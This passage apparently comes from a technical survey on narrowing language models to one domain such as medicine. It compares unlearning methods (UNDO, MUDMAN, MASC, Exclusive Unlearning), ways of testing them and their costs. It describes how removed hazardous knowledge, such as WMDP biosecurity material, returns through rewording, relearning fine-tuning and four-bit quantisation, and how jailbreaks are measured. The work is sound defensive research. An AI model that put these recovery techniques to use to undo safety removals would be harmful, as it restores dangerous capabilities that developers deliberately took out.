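| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the attack took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression did little harm to performance on general text and some harm to performance on biology. Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for that model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Document filtering alone gave larger models no more resistance than smaller ones. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

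These figures are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two measures differ. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well models predicted the text of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so a filtered model could probably catch up with it partly by learning how research papers are written. In their tests on medical questions, the suppressed models stayed behind the filtered ones even after longer retraining. Developers should therefore be wary of any single figure for how long a model resists retraining.

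Larger models could also learn more from each passage the filter misses. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become less effective again beyond some model size, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question. Developers rarely publish how much data they filter, so it is hard to learn about this from commercial models.

### Turning the idea round

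In a passive version of gradient routing, the developer would label what the hospital wants and treat everything else as removable. Medical text would train the permanent weights, and all other text would train only removable weights, which the developer would delete at the end.

Parts of this design already exist. In Selective Gradient Masking, text labelled as wanted trains the permanent weights with the removable part switched off. In GRAM, a developer chooses which modules to keep for each group of users, much like an allowlist. But GRAM always includes its general part, which learns from all data not labelled as special. Unforeseen dangerous knowledge would end up there, so GRAM is still active scoping.

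DEMix is the closest test of the reversed design because it has no large general part that learns from all the text. It did very badly, with a ratio of 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues think each module had to learn basic language again from its own small share of the data.

The reversed design would have the same problem. If only medical text changes the permanent weights, deleting the removable part leaves roughly a model trained on medicine alone, the approach that failed for Sasaki and colleagues.

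The developer could let general text change the permanent weights some of the time, as GRAM does with text from its special domains. In GRAM's tests on children's stories, raising the share of special-domain text that did so from none to all improved the ratio on general topics from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. None of these experiments tested this compromise with only the wanted domain labelled. Such a test would show how much general text a medical model needs and how much unwanted knowledge comes with it.

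## Checking that the ability is gone, and making removal last

Suppose the hospital has narrowed a model to medicine and wants to know whether its virology ability is gone. It could test the model on medicine, unrelated subjects, subjects close to medicine and reworded requests, and then measure how fast the model relearns what it lost, which takes the most work. If the model fails an easier check, the hospital can skip the later ones, but it still needs to run them if the model passes.

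### Medical performance and unrelated subjects

Medical accuracy shows whether the model is still useful, but not whether the ability is gone. The test questions should be ones that were not used in training. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, removed facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After negative preference optimisation, accuracy on the retain questions used in training rose from 28% to 77%. On new questions about equally related topics, it fell from 36% to 21%, a loss that a developer who tested only on the retain questions would have mistaken for a large improvement.

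A drop in accuracy on exams in unrelated subjects, such as those in MMLU, is an unwanted side effect in active scoping but the intended result in passive scoping, where the tester wants accuracy to fall to the level of guessing. That level depends on the number of answer options, so raw scores can mislead. The table shows results for the largest model that Sasaki and colleagues trained to keep only its ability in medicine. The last column gives the share of the model's original margin above guessing that remained.

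| Test | Options | Before | After | Margin that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 2 | 77% | 64% | 52% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 4 | 76% | 48% | 45% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 4 | 60% | 35% | 30% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 4 | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 4 | 44% | 23% | 0% |

A tester who ran only MMLU would conclude that the model had lost all ability outside medicine, while one who ran only PIQA would conclude that it had kept half.

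### Subjects close to the boundary

General exams also say little about where a removal stops. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a test for this from Wikipedia. Their program assigns a topic to each WMDP biosecurity question, ranks the thousand articles closest to it in meaning, and has a language model write five multiple-choice questions on each. If $U(\theta, c)$ is a model's accuracy on topic $c$, the damage at distance $x$ from the target is

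$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c\,:\,d(c)=x}\left[U(\theta_0, c) - U(\theta, c)\right].$$

Rinberg and colleagues applied the test to eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Damage was greatest near the target and generally shrank with distance, but every method also noticeably harmed performance on distant topics. Earlier MMLU tests of the same models had shown very little loss. For the two methods also tried on other models, the curves were almost the same as on Llama, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

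Peleg and colleagues draw the boundary more finely. For each topic to forget, they wrote retain questions in 16 tiers of decreasing relatedness. The nearest tier for the Challenger disaster covers other facts about the same spacecraft, such as the year of its first flight. The table shows accuracy on these questions after training with a retain set that didn't include the nearest tier:

| Method | Nearest tier | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 |
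|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 36% | 48% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 14% | 19% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 16% | 21% | 38% |
| RMU | 0% | 38% | 45% |

RMU seemed to do little harm in the outer tiers, but the model could no longer answer anything about the spacecraft. RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, even in a question about spelling, but not when the word was lowercase. Peleg and colleagues then added examples from the nearest tier to the retain set, along with unrelated questions that shared the wording or sentence structure of the forget questions. With gradient ascent, this raised average accuracy on all the retained questions from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model.

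An average can hide this kind of damage. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, made an image classifier forget aquarium fish and scored the four other kinds of fish separately from the 95 remaining classes. With a method called DELETE, accuracy fell from 80% to 3% on the other fish, but only from 85% to 82% on the remaining classes. Averaged over all 99 retained classes, accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which a tester might well accept.

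Removing one ability can damage related abilities because the model uses the same features for them. For example, one way to make a classifier fail on aquarium fish is to damage whatever it uses to recognise fish in general. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report, found that training a language model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also makes it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The training may mostly be disrupting how the model processes the word "capital".

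Repairing the neighbours afterwards can bring the target back. Suppose two forgotten images each have a loss of 5. Training on other fish might lower one loss to 0.1, and the optimiser can keep the average at 5 by raising the other to 9.9. The average suggests that nothing has changed, but the model recognises the first image again. Cheng and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after the repair as $a_1 \le \dots \le a_N$ and $b_1 \le \dots \le b_N$ and compute

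$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2},$$

which is 4.9 in this example, although the average hasn't moved. With the penalty, their classifier recognised 78% of the other fish and 2% of the aquarium fish. Without it, accuracy on aquarium fish went back up to 14%. Their experiments used image classifiers and a small text classifier, so the numbers may not carry over to large language models.

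In passive scoping, shared features cause the opposite problem. The retain set protects the features that medicine uses, so dangerous abilities that rely on the same features tend to remain, as Sasaki and colleagues found with health and biology questions. The hospital should use most of its boundary questions to test for these remaining abilities, in subjects such as microbiology and toxicology.

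### Rephrased and indirect requests

A model that fails a question may still answer it when it is worded differently. Peleg and colleagues therefore test each fact with three questions. For example, the direct question is how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. The reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The indirect question is how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, without naming the shuttle. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model can't answer any of the three.

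After RMU, direct questions recovered 4% of the facts, direct and indirect questions together recovered 80%, and reverse questions recovered all of them. After negative preference optimisation, direct questions recovered 16% and reverse questions 92%. Adding reverse questions to the training data reduced the share of facts that at least one wording could recover from 96% to 12% for negative preference optimisation, but the share stayed at 100% for RMU.

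*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also found that multi-step reasoning questions often recovered more forgotten knowledge than single-step ones, for five methods and most of the models tested. Rinberg and colleagues saw much less suppression on new questions about a WMDP topic than on the WMDP questions. A low WMDP score could therefore mean that a model has lost little more than the ability to answer those particular questions.

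Even compressing a model can bring back removed knowledge. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a model treated with negative preference optimisation scored 2 on the material it was supposed to forget. Storing each weight in four bits to save memory raised the score to 30, while eight bits made no difference. If the hospital plans to run a compressed version, it should test that version.

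A model that answers a reworded question still has the knowledge, but failing every rewording doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because the tester may not have found the right wording. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends also comparing the model's internal activity with that of a model retrained without the data, because output tests can overstate forgetting.

### Relearning, compared with a model that never learned

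A relearning test trains the altered model a little further and measures how quickly the ability returns. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why testing answers isn't enough. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages until the two models' predictions almost matched, so a test of their answers could hardly have distinguished them. When both models were trained on Korean text, however, the imitator learned the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained on the same outputs from the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The same thing happened with arithmetic.

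The right comparison is therefore a model that never learned the ability, which researchers call an oracle. Suppose the hospital's original model scored 70% on a four-option virology exam, and the altered model and an oracle both score 25%. The tester trains both on the same virology text and gets these invented results:

| Training examples | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
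| Altered model | 25% | 42% | 55% | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| Oracle | 25% | 27% | 31% | 39% | 55% | 66% |

The altered model reaches 55% after 200 examples and the oracle after 800. Let $n_{\text{altered}}$ and $n_{\text{oracle}}$ be the numbers of examples they need to reach the same score. Then

$$\frac{n_{\text{altered}}}{n_{\text{oracle}}} = \frac{200}{800} = 0.25.$$

A ratio near 1 would mean the virology had been removed. Here the altered model needs only a quarter as many examples as the oracle, so much of the virology must still be in its weights. Without the oracle's curve, we couldn't tell whether 200 examples is a lot or a little, because that depends on how hard the exam is.

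Some changes make a network harder to train, so a ratio above 1 isn't evidence of more thorough removal. *UNO* (2025) compared altered image generators with a retrained oracle. Every altered model recovered less than the oracle on handwritten digits but more on celebrity faces, so a good result on one subject may not predict the result on another.

Training settings matter too. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates on each model and reported the most successful attack at every step. An attacker would also search for the best rate, so testing at only one can make a weak removal look strong.

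The training text should vary as well. In-domain text, such as virology papers, gives the strongest test, but some of what the model recovers will be newly learned. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest a cleaner test that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024. The tester trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about others that don't overlap with them. If those return too, the model must have kept them. Training on harmless text tests the effect of routine updates. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) confirms that such training can restore forgotten content, and according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a model's resistance to in-domain text can differ markedly from its resistance to harmless text.

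*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduces J-Access, a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge remains in a model. It may be an easier way to get an early warning that this knowledge could return. Models with higher values before an attack recovered more of the knowledge afterwards, but the measure couldn't predict which facts would return. A developer might use it to choose between two versions of a model, but not to confirm that a particular fact is gone.

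An oracle for passive scoping is hard to obtain, because a model trained on medicine alone would probably be too poor at language to learn virology at a normal rate. A better oracle would have ordinary general training with one subject left out, like the filtered models described earlier. The hospital would need one for each subject it tests, which restricts it to a few subjects and to models that other developers have already filtered. It could also invent facts about a made-up subject and compare how fast the altered model learns them with how fast it learns real virology. This is only a rough control, because invented facts may be easier or harder to learn than real ones.

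### Sampling everything else

Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as lopsided. The facts to forget form a short list, which the tester has to probe in many wordings, while the knowledge to keep is everything else, which nobody can list. Passive scoping combines both difficulties in testing what was removed, because the tester has to probe an endless list of subjects, each in many wordings. The hospital could draw a sample as follows.

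1. Rank the articles of an encyclopaedia by their distance from medicine, as Rinberg and colleagues do for hazardous topics, and divide them into near, middle and far bands.
2. Draw topics at random from each band, and keep only those the original model can answer questions about. A wrong answer on any other topic shows nothing.
3. Add skills that encyclopaedia articles don't cover, such as coding, translation and planning.
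4. Add dangerous subjects deliberately and report them separately, because a random draw would rarely include them.
5. Ask about each topic directly, in reverse and indirectly, and require written answers.
6. Run relearning tests on a smaller random selection.

The bands should be wide. In a study by Rinberg and colleagues, people agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one of two topics was close to the target and the other distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. Someone should also look through the near band, because the ranking confuses senses of a word. For example, it places blood oranges close to the herbicide Agent Orange.

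Written answers matter because guessing adds a lot of noise to multiple-choice scores. A model that guesses at random on five four-option questions gets three or more right about 10% of the time.

Suppose the hospital tests $n$ random topics from a band and finds no surviving knowledge. If a share $p$ of the band had survived, the chance of missing all of it would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

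$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 clean topics, the hospital can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the band would respond to questions like these. In a band of 100,000 topics, that could be nearly 3,000 topics. If it runs relearning tests on 20 topics and none comes back faster than in a suitable oracle, it can be 95% confident only that less than 14% of the band would come back faster.

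These limits apply to topics drawn at random, but an attacker would look for topics the model can still handle. The tester also can't conclude from a clean sample that the model has lost a particular subject, such as virology, unless the sample included it. So the hospital still has to write some negative examples for testing, even if it needed none for training. It should not use those examples to choose settings, or the final test results will look better than they should.

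### UNDO: suppress, damage, distil

The imitation experiment suggests a remedy, because the student that started from random weights learned its teacher's behavior but not the ability still hidden in the teacher. Lee and colleagues first tried this with ordinary unlearning methods, suppressing the unwanted ability and then distilling the suppressed model into a new network of the same size. The new network resisted relearning far better than its teacher, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. But the distillation took about as many training steps as the original pretraining.

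Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) reduces the cost by starting from a damaged copy of the teacher.

1. **Suppress.** An ordinary method makes the model fail at the unwanted task. Lee and colleagues mostly used MaxEnt on the forget set, with ordinary training on the retain set.
2. **Add noise.** Every weight in a copy of the suppressed model shrinks and receives some random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

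3. **Distil.** The damaged copy learns to reproduce the suppressed model's predictions on unlabelled training text, by minimising the KL divergence between the two. In the main experiments, it trains until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted task or has gone through the pretraining data once.

Here $N$ is a fresh set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to destroy, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 with a random draw of −0.5 becomes $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.06 \times (-0.5) = 0.29$. Most of the change comes from shrinking, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone ($\beta = 0$) can also work. At $\alpha = \beta = 1$, random weights replace the old network entirely.

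The distillation step rebuilds only what shows in the teacher's predictions. More damage destroys more of the hidden ability, but it also takes longer to repair. To measure the benefit, let $P$ be a model's performance on the unwanted task after relearning. The robustness score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}.$$

If relearning brought the suppressed model to 80%, a model trained on filtered data to 20%, and the UNDO model to 35%, the score would be $(35-80)/(20-80) = 0.75$. A score of 1 means the UNDO model resists relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

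Lee and colleagues removed Korean from the bilingual model, and multiplication and division from a model with 300 million weights that also did addition and subtraction. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The strongest settings matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Two methods designed to resist relearning, SAM and RepNoise, lost much of their effect after 500 steps of retraining, while UNDO resisted retraining better.

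In distillation, the student model can only be as good as its teacher. The original arithmetic model got about 87% of both the wanted and the unwanted problems right. After MaxEnt, it got 80% of the wanted problems and 1% of the unwanted ones right. After RMU, it got 62% and 7%, and distillation helped less than it did after MaxEnt.

Results on a real pretrained model were weaker. With Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed relearning in every setup but lowered MMLU accuracy by about five percentage points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues used only $\alpha = 0.25$, because MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 37% at $\alpha = 0.35$ and to the level of random guessing at $\alpha = 0.6$. They attribute these losses to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% as many as Gemma's pretraining. A large developer could afford a much longer repair,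 but a hospital probably couldn't.

UNDO as published needs a forget set for the first step. Exclusive Unlearning could in principle replace that step, since it trains the model toward the same uniform target as MaxEnt but uses text that the model writes itself. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Sasaki and colleagues tested this combination. It could fix Exclusive Unlearning's main weakness, which is that a few hundred ordinary examples undo it. But the teacher would produce sensible text only about medicine, so the damaged student would have to relearn grammar and general vocabulary from medical text. A lightly damaged student would keep its command of language but also more of what it was supposed to lose, while a heavily damaged one would come close to the models trained from random weights that never learned to write. The teacher could generate far more medical text than the 52,000 instructions,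 which might help.

### Disruption Masking: change only what both data sets allow

UNDO damages the whole network and then repairs the useful part. Sondej and colleagues try to avoid the damage in the first place. They compute two gradients for each weight, one for an unlearning loss on the forget set ($g_u$) and one for the ordinary loss on the retain set ($g_r$). Disruption Masking allows an unlearning update only where the signs agree:

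$$g = m\,g_u.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 when the product $g_u g_r$ is positive and 0 when it isn't. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so when the signs agree, a small enough step lowers both losses. Suppose three weights have unlearning gradients of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and retain gradients of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05. The first and third weights change, but the second stays fixed because a step that lowered the unlearning loss would raise the retain loss. Signs from a single batch are unreliable, so the method uses a running average of recent retain gradients.

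The full method, MUDMAN, adds two steps. It regularly copies the model, trains the copy to recover the unwanted ability, and computes the unlearning gradients on that copy. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning soon switches the unwanted circuits off, so that they no longer show up in the gradients, and that retraining the copy switches them back on. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradients to a constant size, because they shrink as training goes on.

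MUDMAN was tested by removing either Python ability or hazardous biology knowledge from three models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, then measuring the result after relearning. It beat TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker, by 40%, and most of the gain came from the masking. For a fair comparison, each method's settings were tuned over hundreds of trials using the score after relearning, which requires a test of the unwanted ability.

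*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the idea some independent support. It found that how selectively a model's weights were changed predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than how far they moved. This isn't necessarily evidence against UNDO, which moves the weights a long way but then rebuilds the wanted abilities.

The evidence for lasting removal is still thin. A commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, which describes the same work, wanted to see full relearning curves because the models might have caught up if trained longer. The commenter also found the effect on WMDP surprisingly small and expected methods like UNDO to be safer against unforeseen attacks. One of the researchers agreed that the drop was underwhelming and attributed it to insufficient selectivity and a biology forget set that overlapped little with WMDP. The researcher also reported that a newer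 version lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% with hardly any harm to performance on general text.

The progress report suggests applying selective unlearning before distillation, because any damage to the teacher passes to the student. The RMU result in arithmetic fits this advice.

Disruption Masking needs both a forget set and a retain set, and Sondej and colleagues did not combine it with a retain-only method. Text written by the model could supply the unlearning gradient, and medical examples could supply the retain gradient. The mask would then block changes that hurt performance on medical text, including changes to the grammar it relies on. It would also tend to protect any virology knowledge that shares weights with medical knowledge. MUDMAN's simulated attacker would also be hard to use, because it has to practise recovering a particular ability and a passive method doesn't specify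 one.

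## What it costs over many models and domains

A hospital that narrows one model to medicine pays for the work once. A software company might offer narrow assistants for ten fields, such as medicine, law and tax, with a version of each on five general models. The total cost of these 50 combinations depends mostly on how much of the work the company has to repeat for each one.

### Which costs grow with what

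| Cost | What it covers | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Retain sets, forget sets, labels | Domains, since the same medical examples can train every model |
| Compute | Generating text and training | Models and domains |
| Tuning and testing | Trying settings, running exams, jailbreaks and relearning tests | Models and domains, though people write the questions only once |
| Storing and serving | Disk space, GPU memory, checks at run time | Models and domains, unless several domains share the same weights |

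With $M$ models and $D$ domains, the total is roughly

$$D\,g + M D\,(r\,c + t + s),$$

where $g$ is the cost of guidance for one domain, $c$ the cost of one removal run and $r$ the number of settings tried. Testing one finished model costs $t$, and storing and serving it costs $s$. For the company this comes to $10g + 50(rc + t + s)$.

Active scoping can avoid some of this multiplication. Neither the law assistant nor the tax assistant needs virology, so one edited copy of each model could serve every field that doesn't need it. The company would then edit five models instead of 50. Passive scoping doesn't allow this because it produces a different model for each domain.

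When removal requests arrive one after another, forget-set methods can damage the model a little more each round. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports scores for a Llama 2 chat model after 300 successive requests. With gradient ascent plus a retain term, the model scored 41% on MMLU and 20% on grade-school arithmetic, compared with 47% and 27% for the reference model. With gradient ascent alone, it scored zero on arithmetic.

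### A worked sum for Exclusive Unlearning

Training takes about six operations per weight for every token. Generating text takes about two, because it needs no gradients. Sasaki and colleagues train on 40,000 conversations that the model writes itself. If each had 512 tokens, the forgetting side of one run on a model with seven billion weights would need

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 40{,}000 \times 512 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{17}$$

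operations. The real conversations are much shorter, with 64 tokens for the invented user message and 128 for the reply, or 192 in all. The run also trains on 40,000 retain examples, and the sum below assumes 250 tokens for each.

| Part of one run | 512 tokens per conversation | 192 tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the conversations | $8.6 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
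| Generating them | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Training on the retain set | $4.2 \times 10^{17}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Total | $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{17}$ |

At the real length, the retain set costs about as much as the forgetting.

We can convert operations into hours using the distillation runs of Lee and colleagues, which took about seven hours on one H200 GPU. They passed 300 million tokens through a teacher and a student of two billion weights each, or roughly $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. At that speed, one Exclusive Unlearning run would take a little over an hour. The real time would be somewhat longer because generation usually runs less efficiently than training.

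Trying five values of $\lambda$ for each of the 50 combinations would take 250 runs. If all five models have seven billion weights, these runs would need $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 12 days on the same GPU. That is less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B on two trillion tokens. The company could save about an eighth of the operations in these runs by having each original model generate its conversations once, as in the earlier Japanese version of the method, and reusing them for every domain and setting.

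The guidance looks far more expensive. At one minute per example, a specialist would need nearly four working years to check ten retain sets of 40,000 examples each. Sasaki and colleagues avoided this work because public collections already existed for medicine and mathematics, but a company might find nothing comparable for tax law.

### Testing can cost more than removal

Sasaki and colleagues used 6,657 harmful questions and jailbreaks. If each answer is 256 tokens long, generating them all takes about 3% of the compute of a removal run, not counting reading the prompts or judging the answers.

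Relearning tests take much more compute. In their language experiments, Lee and colleagues ran the relearning attack at ten learning rates, training on about eight million tokens each time. On a seven-billion-weight model, all ten runs together need $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, four times as many as the removal. Testing 20 out-of-scope topics this way on each of the 50 finished models would take more than six months on one GPU, and the company would also need comparison models that had never learned those topics.

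It therefore makes sense to test each model with 400 examples first. That many ordinary instructions undid much of Exclusive Unlearning, so a test of this size would probably expose most failures with a tiny fraction of the compute. Only models that pass it need the long test.

Storing many models on disk is cheap, but running them is expensive. A seven-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 50 of them need 700 gigabytes of disk space. Each one also needs GPU memory whenever it is running, even if only a few tax advisers use it.

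Exclusive Unlearning uses extra compute for every refused request, because the system generates 256 tokens before it classifies the output as gibberish. After about 240,000 refusals, this check has used as much compute as removing the abilities did. A probe that classifies the request can trigger a refusal before the model generates any tokens.

### Forget sets, distillation and modular pretraining compared

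The table applies the same calculation to the other approaches, again for ten domains and five models of seven billion weights each. The calculation assumes that a forget-set method uses 40,000 forget and 40,000 retain examples of 250 tokens each, and that pretraining uses 20 tokens per weight. It leaves out tuning and testing.

| Approach | Training runs | Operations | Models to store |
|---|---|---|---|
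| Exclusive Unlearning | 50 | $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 50 |
| One forget-set edit per model, shared by all domains | 5 | $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 5 |
| The same edit, followed by UNDO with 300 million tokens | 5 | $8.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 5 |
| Modular pretraining (GRAM) | 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 5 |
| Filtered pretraining for every combination | 50 | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 50 |

The methods in the table achieve different results. A shared forget-set edit leaves the tax assistant able to write code and poetry, while Exclusive Unlearning tries to remove both abilities. UNDO damages the edited model and rebuilds it by distillation, which takes more compute but makes the removal more lasting.

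The distillation figure is also a minimum. In their small language and arithmetic models, Lee and colleagues needed 20% to 35% of the pretraining data to repair stronger damage. Processing the same share of Gemma-2-2B's data on one H200 would take one to two years at the speed of their own runs. They point out that many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run. These developers would pay little extra to add an unlearning step first.

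A developer who is about to pretrain a model would use most of the compute in the GRAM figure anyway. Roland and colleagues gave GRAM the same training compute as an ordinary model, however many configurations it had to support. Storage grows slowly with the number of modules. In their model with 800 million weights, each removable module had 49 million, so four modules added about a quarter to the stored weights. Ten modules of that size would add about 60%, while ten separate models would take ten times the space of one.

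Roland and colleagues also raised the number of modules from four to 20 in small models trained on children's stories. Performance on general topics stayed at a ratio of about 0.88, and performance on the special topics stayed close to the ordinary model's when their modules were on. The models kept slightly more ability on removed topics as modules were added. The researchers kept the total amount of special-topic text fixed, so each module had less to learn from.

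Ten modules allow 1,024 configurations without further training, but nobody could run a full set of tests on all of them. A developer would have to test the few that customers use, and perhaps a random sample of the rest.

A deployer can get a similar saving without pretraining by using low-rank adapters. The company could keep five general models in memory and load a small adapter for each customer. But anyone who can remove the adapter gets the original model back, so this only suits a company that keeps its weights private. It is also unclear whether such a small change could suppress every ability outside one domain.

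### Stopping early: MASC

With most forget-set methods, the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, saves several versions of the model along the way, and then tests them to choose one. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) introduces MASC, which determines during training when to stop.

At each position in a forget text, MASC compares the original next token with the model's likeliest alternatives, usually ten of them. In the simplest version, it computes

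$$q = \frac{p(\text{original})}{p(\text{original}) + \sum_{v} p(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the alternatives. If the original token has a probability of 0.6 and the alternatives add up to 0.3, then $q = 0.67$. Training lowers $q$ where it is too high and has no direct effect on tokens already safely below the limit, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the limit was 0.7. Training stopped once no more than 47.5% of the tokens in a small random sample of forget texts exceeded it.

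The rule gives a guarantee against exact repetition. If at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the $T$ tokens in an answer have $q \le \rho$, the chance of reproducing the whole answer is at most $\rho^{(1-\alpha)T}$, with the exponent rounded up. With the TOFU settings, this bound is $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%, for a 20-token answer. But the stopping rule only checks an average over 8 to 16 texts, so a particular answer may not meet the condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover paraphrases.

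The table gives training times in seconds on one H100 GPU for models with seven billion weights. The last two columns come from MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books.

| Method | Invented authors | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASC | 88 | 139 | 65 |
| RMU | 305 | 1,076 | 1,478 |
| SimNPO | 542 | 1,878 | 2,648 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 907 | 2,518 | 572 |
| Negative preference optimisation with a retain term | 983 | 4,063 | 2,570 |

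MASC takes less time partly because it trains only a low-rank adapter. When Di Gennaro and colleagues trained all the weights instead, it took 141 seconds on TOFU, still less than half as long as RMU.

With MASC, the model's score for knowledge it should keep fell only from 69 to 65 on the books, but from 55 to 23 on the news articles. On the news articles, the score fell only to 42 with RMU and to 44 with negative preference optimisation with a retain term. Those two methods also removed much less of the target knowledge, so MASC's more thorough removal there came with a much larger loss of knowledge the model should have kept.

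MASC saves the developer from choosing among saved versions, but someone still has to choose its settings. The permitted share of tokens above the limit was 47.5% on the author data, 55% on the news and 10% on the books. Raising another setting, the number of alternatives, from 10 to 1,000 on TOFU made training stop slightly earlier and left the answers much closer to the ones the model was supposed to forget.

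A retain-only method can't use the stopping rule directly because it has no forget texts to monitor. The same statistic also barely changed when Di Gennaro and colleagues trained with SimNPO or gradient ascent with a retain term, so each loss probably needs its own stopping rule. For Exclusive Unlearning, a developer could track how uncertain the model becomes on new text it generates. Tracking jailbreak success would be misleading. In the smallest Llama model, jailbreak success fell below 0.5% after 4,000 conversations, but the model still answered up to 10% of plain harmful questions after 10,000 conversations and about 1% after 20,000.

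### What carries over without fresh work

Retain sets can be reused across models. Sasaki and colleagues used the same medical and mathematical examples for all four of theirs. Forget-set methods can also use a retain set from a related subject. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), the model lost less than five percentage points on social science questions with a substitute set, though another method, O3, lost 20. Passive scoping doesn't allow substitutes, because changing the retain set changes the scope.

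Data that works with one unlearning method may not work with another. Lee and colleagues had trouble using the official WMDP texts with methods other than RMU, especially in biology. They suspected that the forget and retain texts differed in so many irrelevant ways that a model could distinguish them without learning the intended boundary. They therefore had a language model rewrite both sets as questions and answers.

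The recipe for self-generated text worked for all four models that Sasaki and colleagues tested, in both domains, but the balance $\lambda$ needed adjusting. In medicine, 0.6 worked for three models, but OLMo-2-1B needed 0.95. In mathematics, 0.6 was enough for that model too. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 everywhere would be cautious, but that value lowered the medical accuracy of OLMo-2-7B from 47.5% to 44.8%. A company would therefore have to check the setting for each combination of model and domain, which is why the worked sum multiplies every run by five.

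Other methods are at least as sensitive to their settings. When Lee and colleagues used MaxEnt on their arithmetic model, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lowered accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep solving from 81% to 48%. RMU's target vector had a size of about 6 in their small models and 80 in Gemma.

Choosing which experts to keep takes few examples but must be repeated for each model. In DeepSeek-R1, Dong and colleagues found over 90% of a domain's key experts with five examples and 99% with 25. Four sets of competition problems led to largely the same experts, so a new dataset in the same field may need no new selection.

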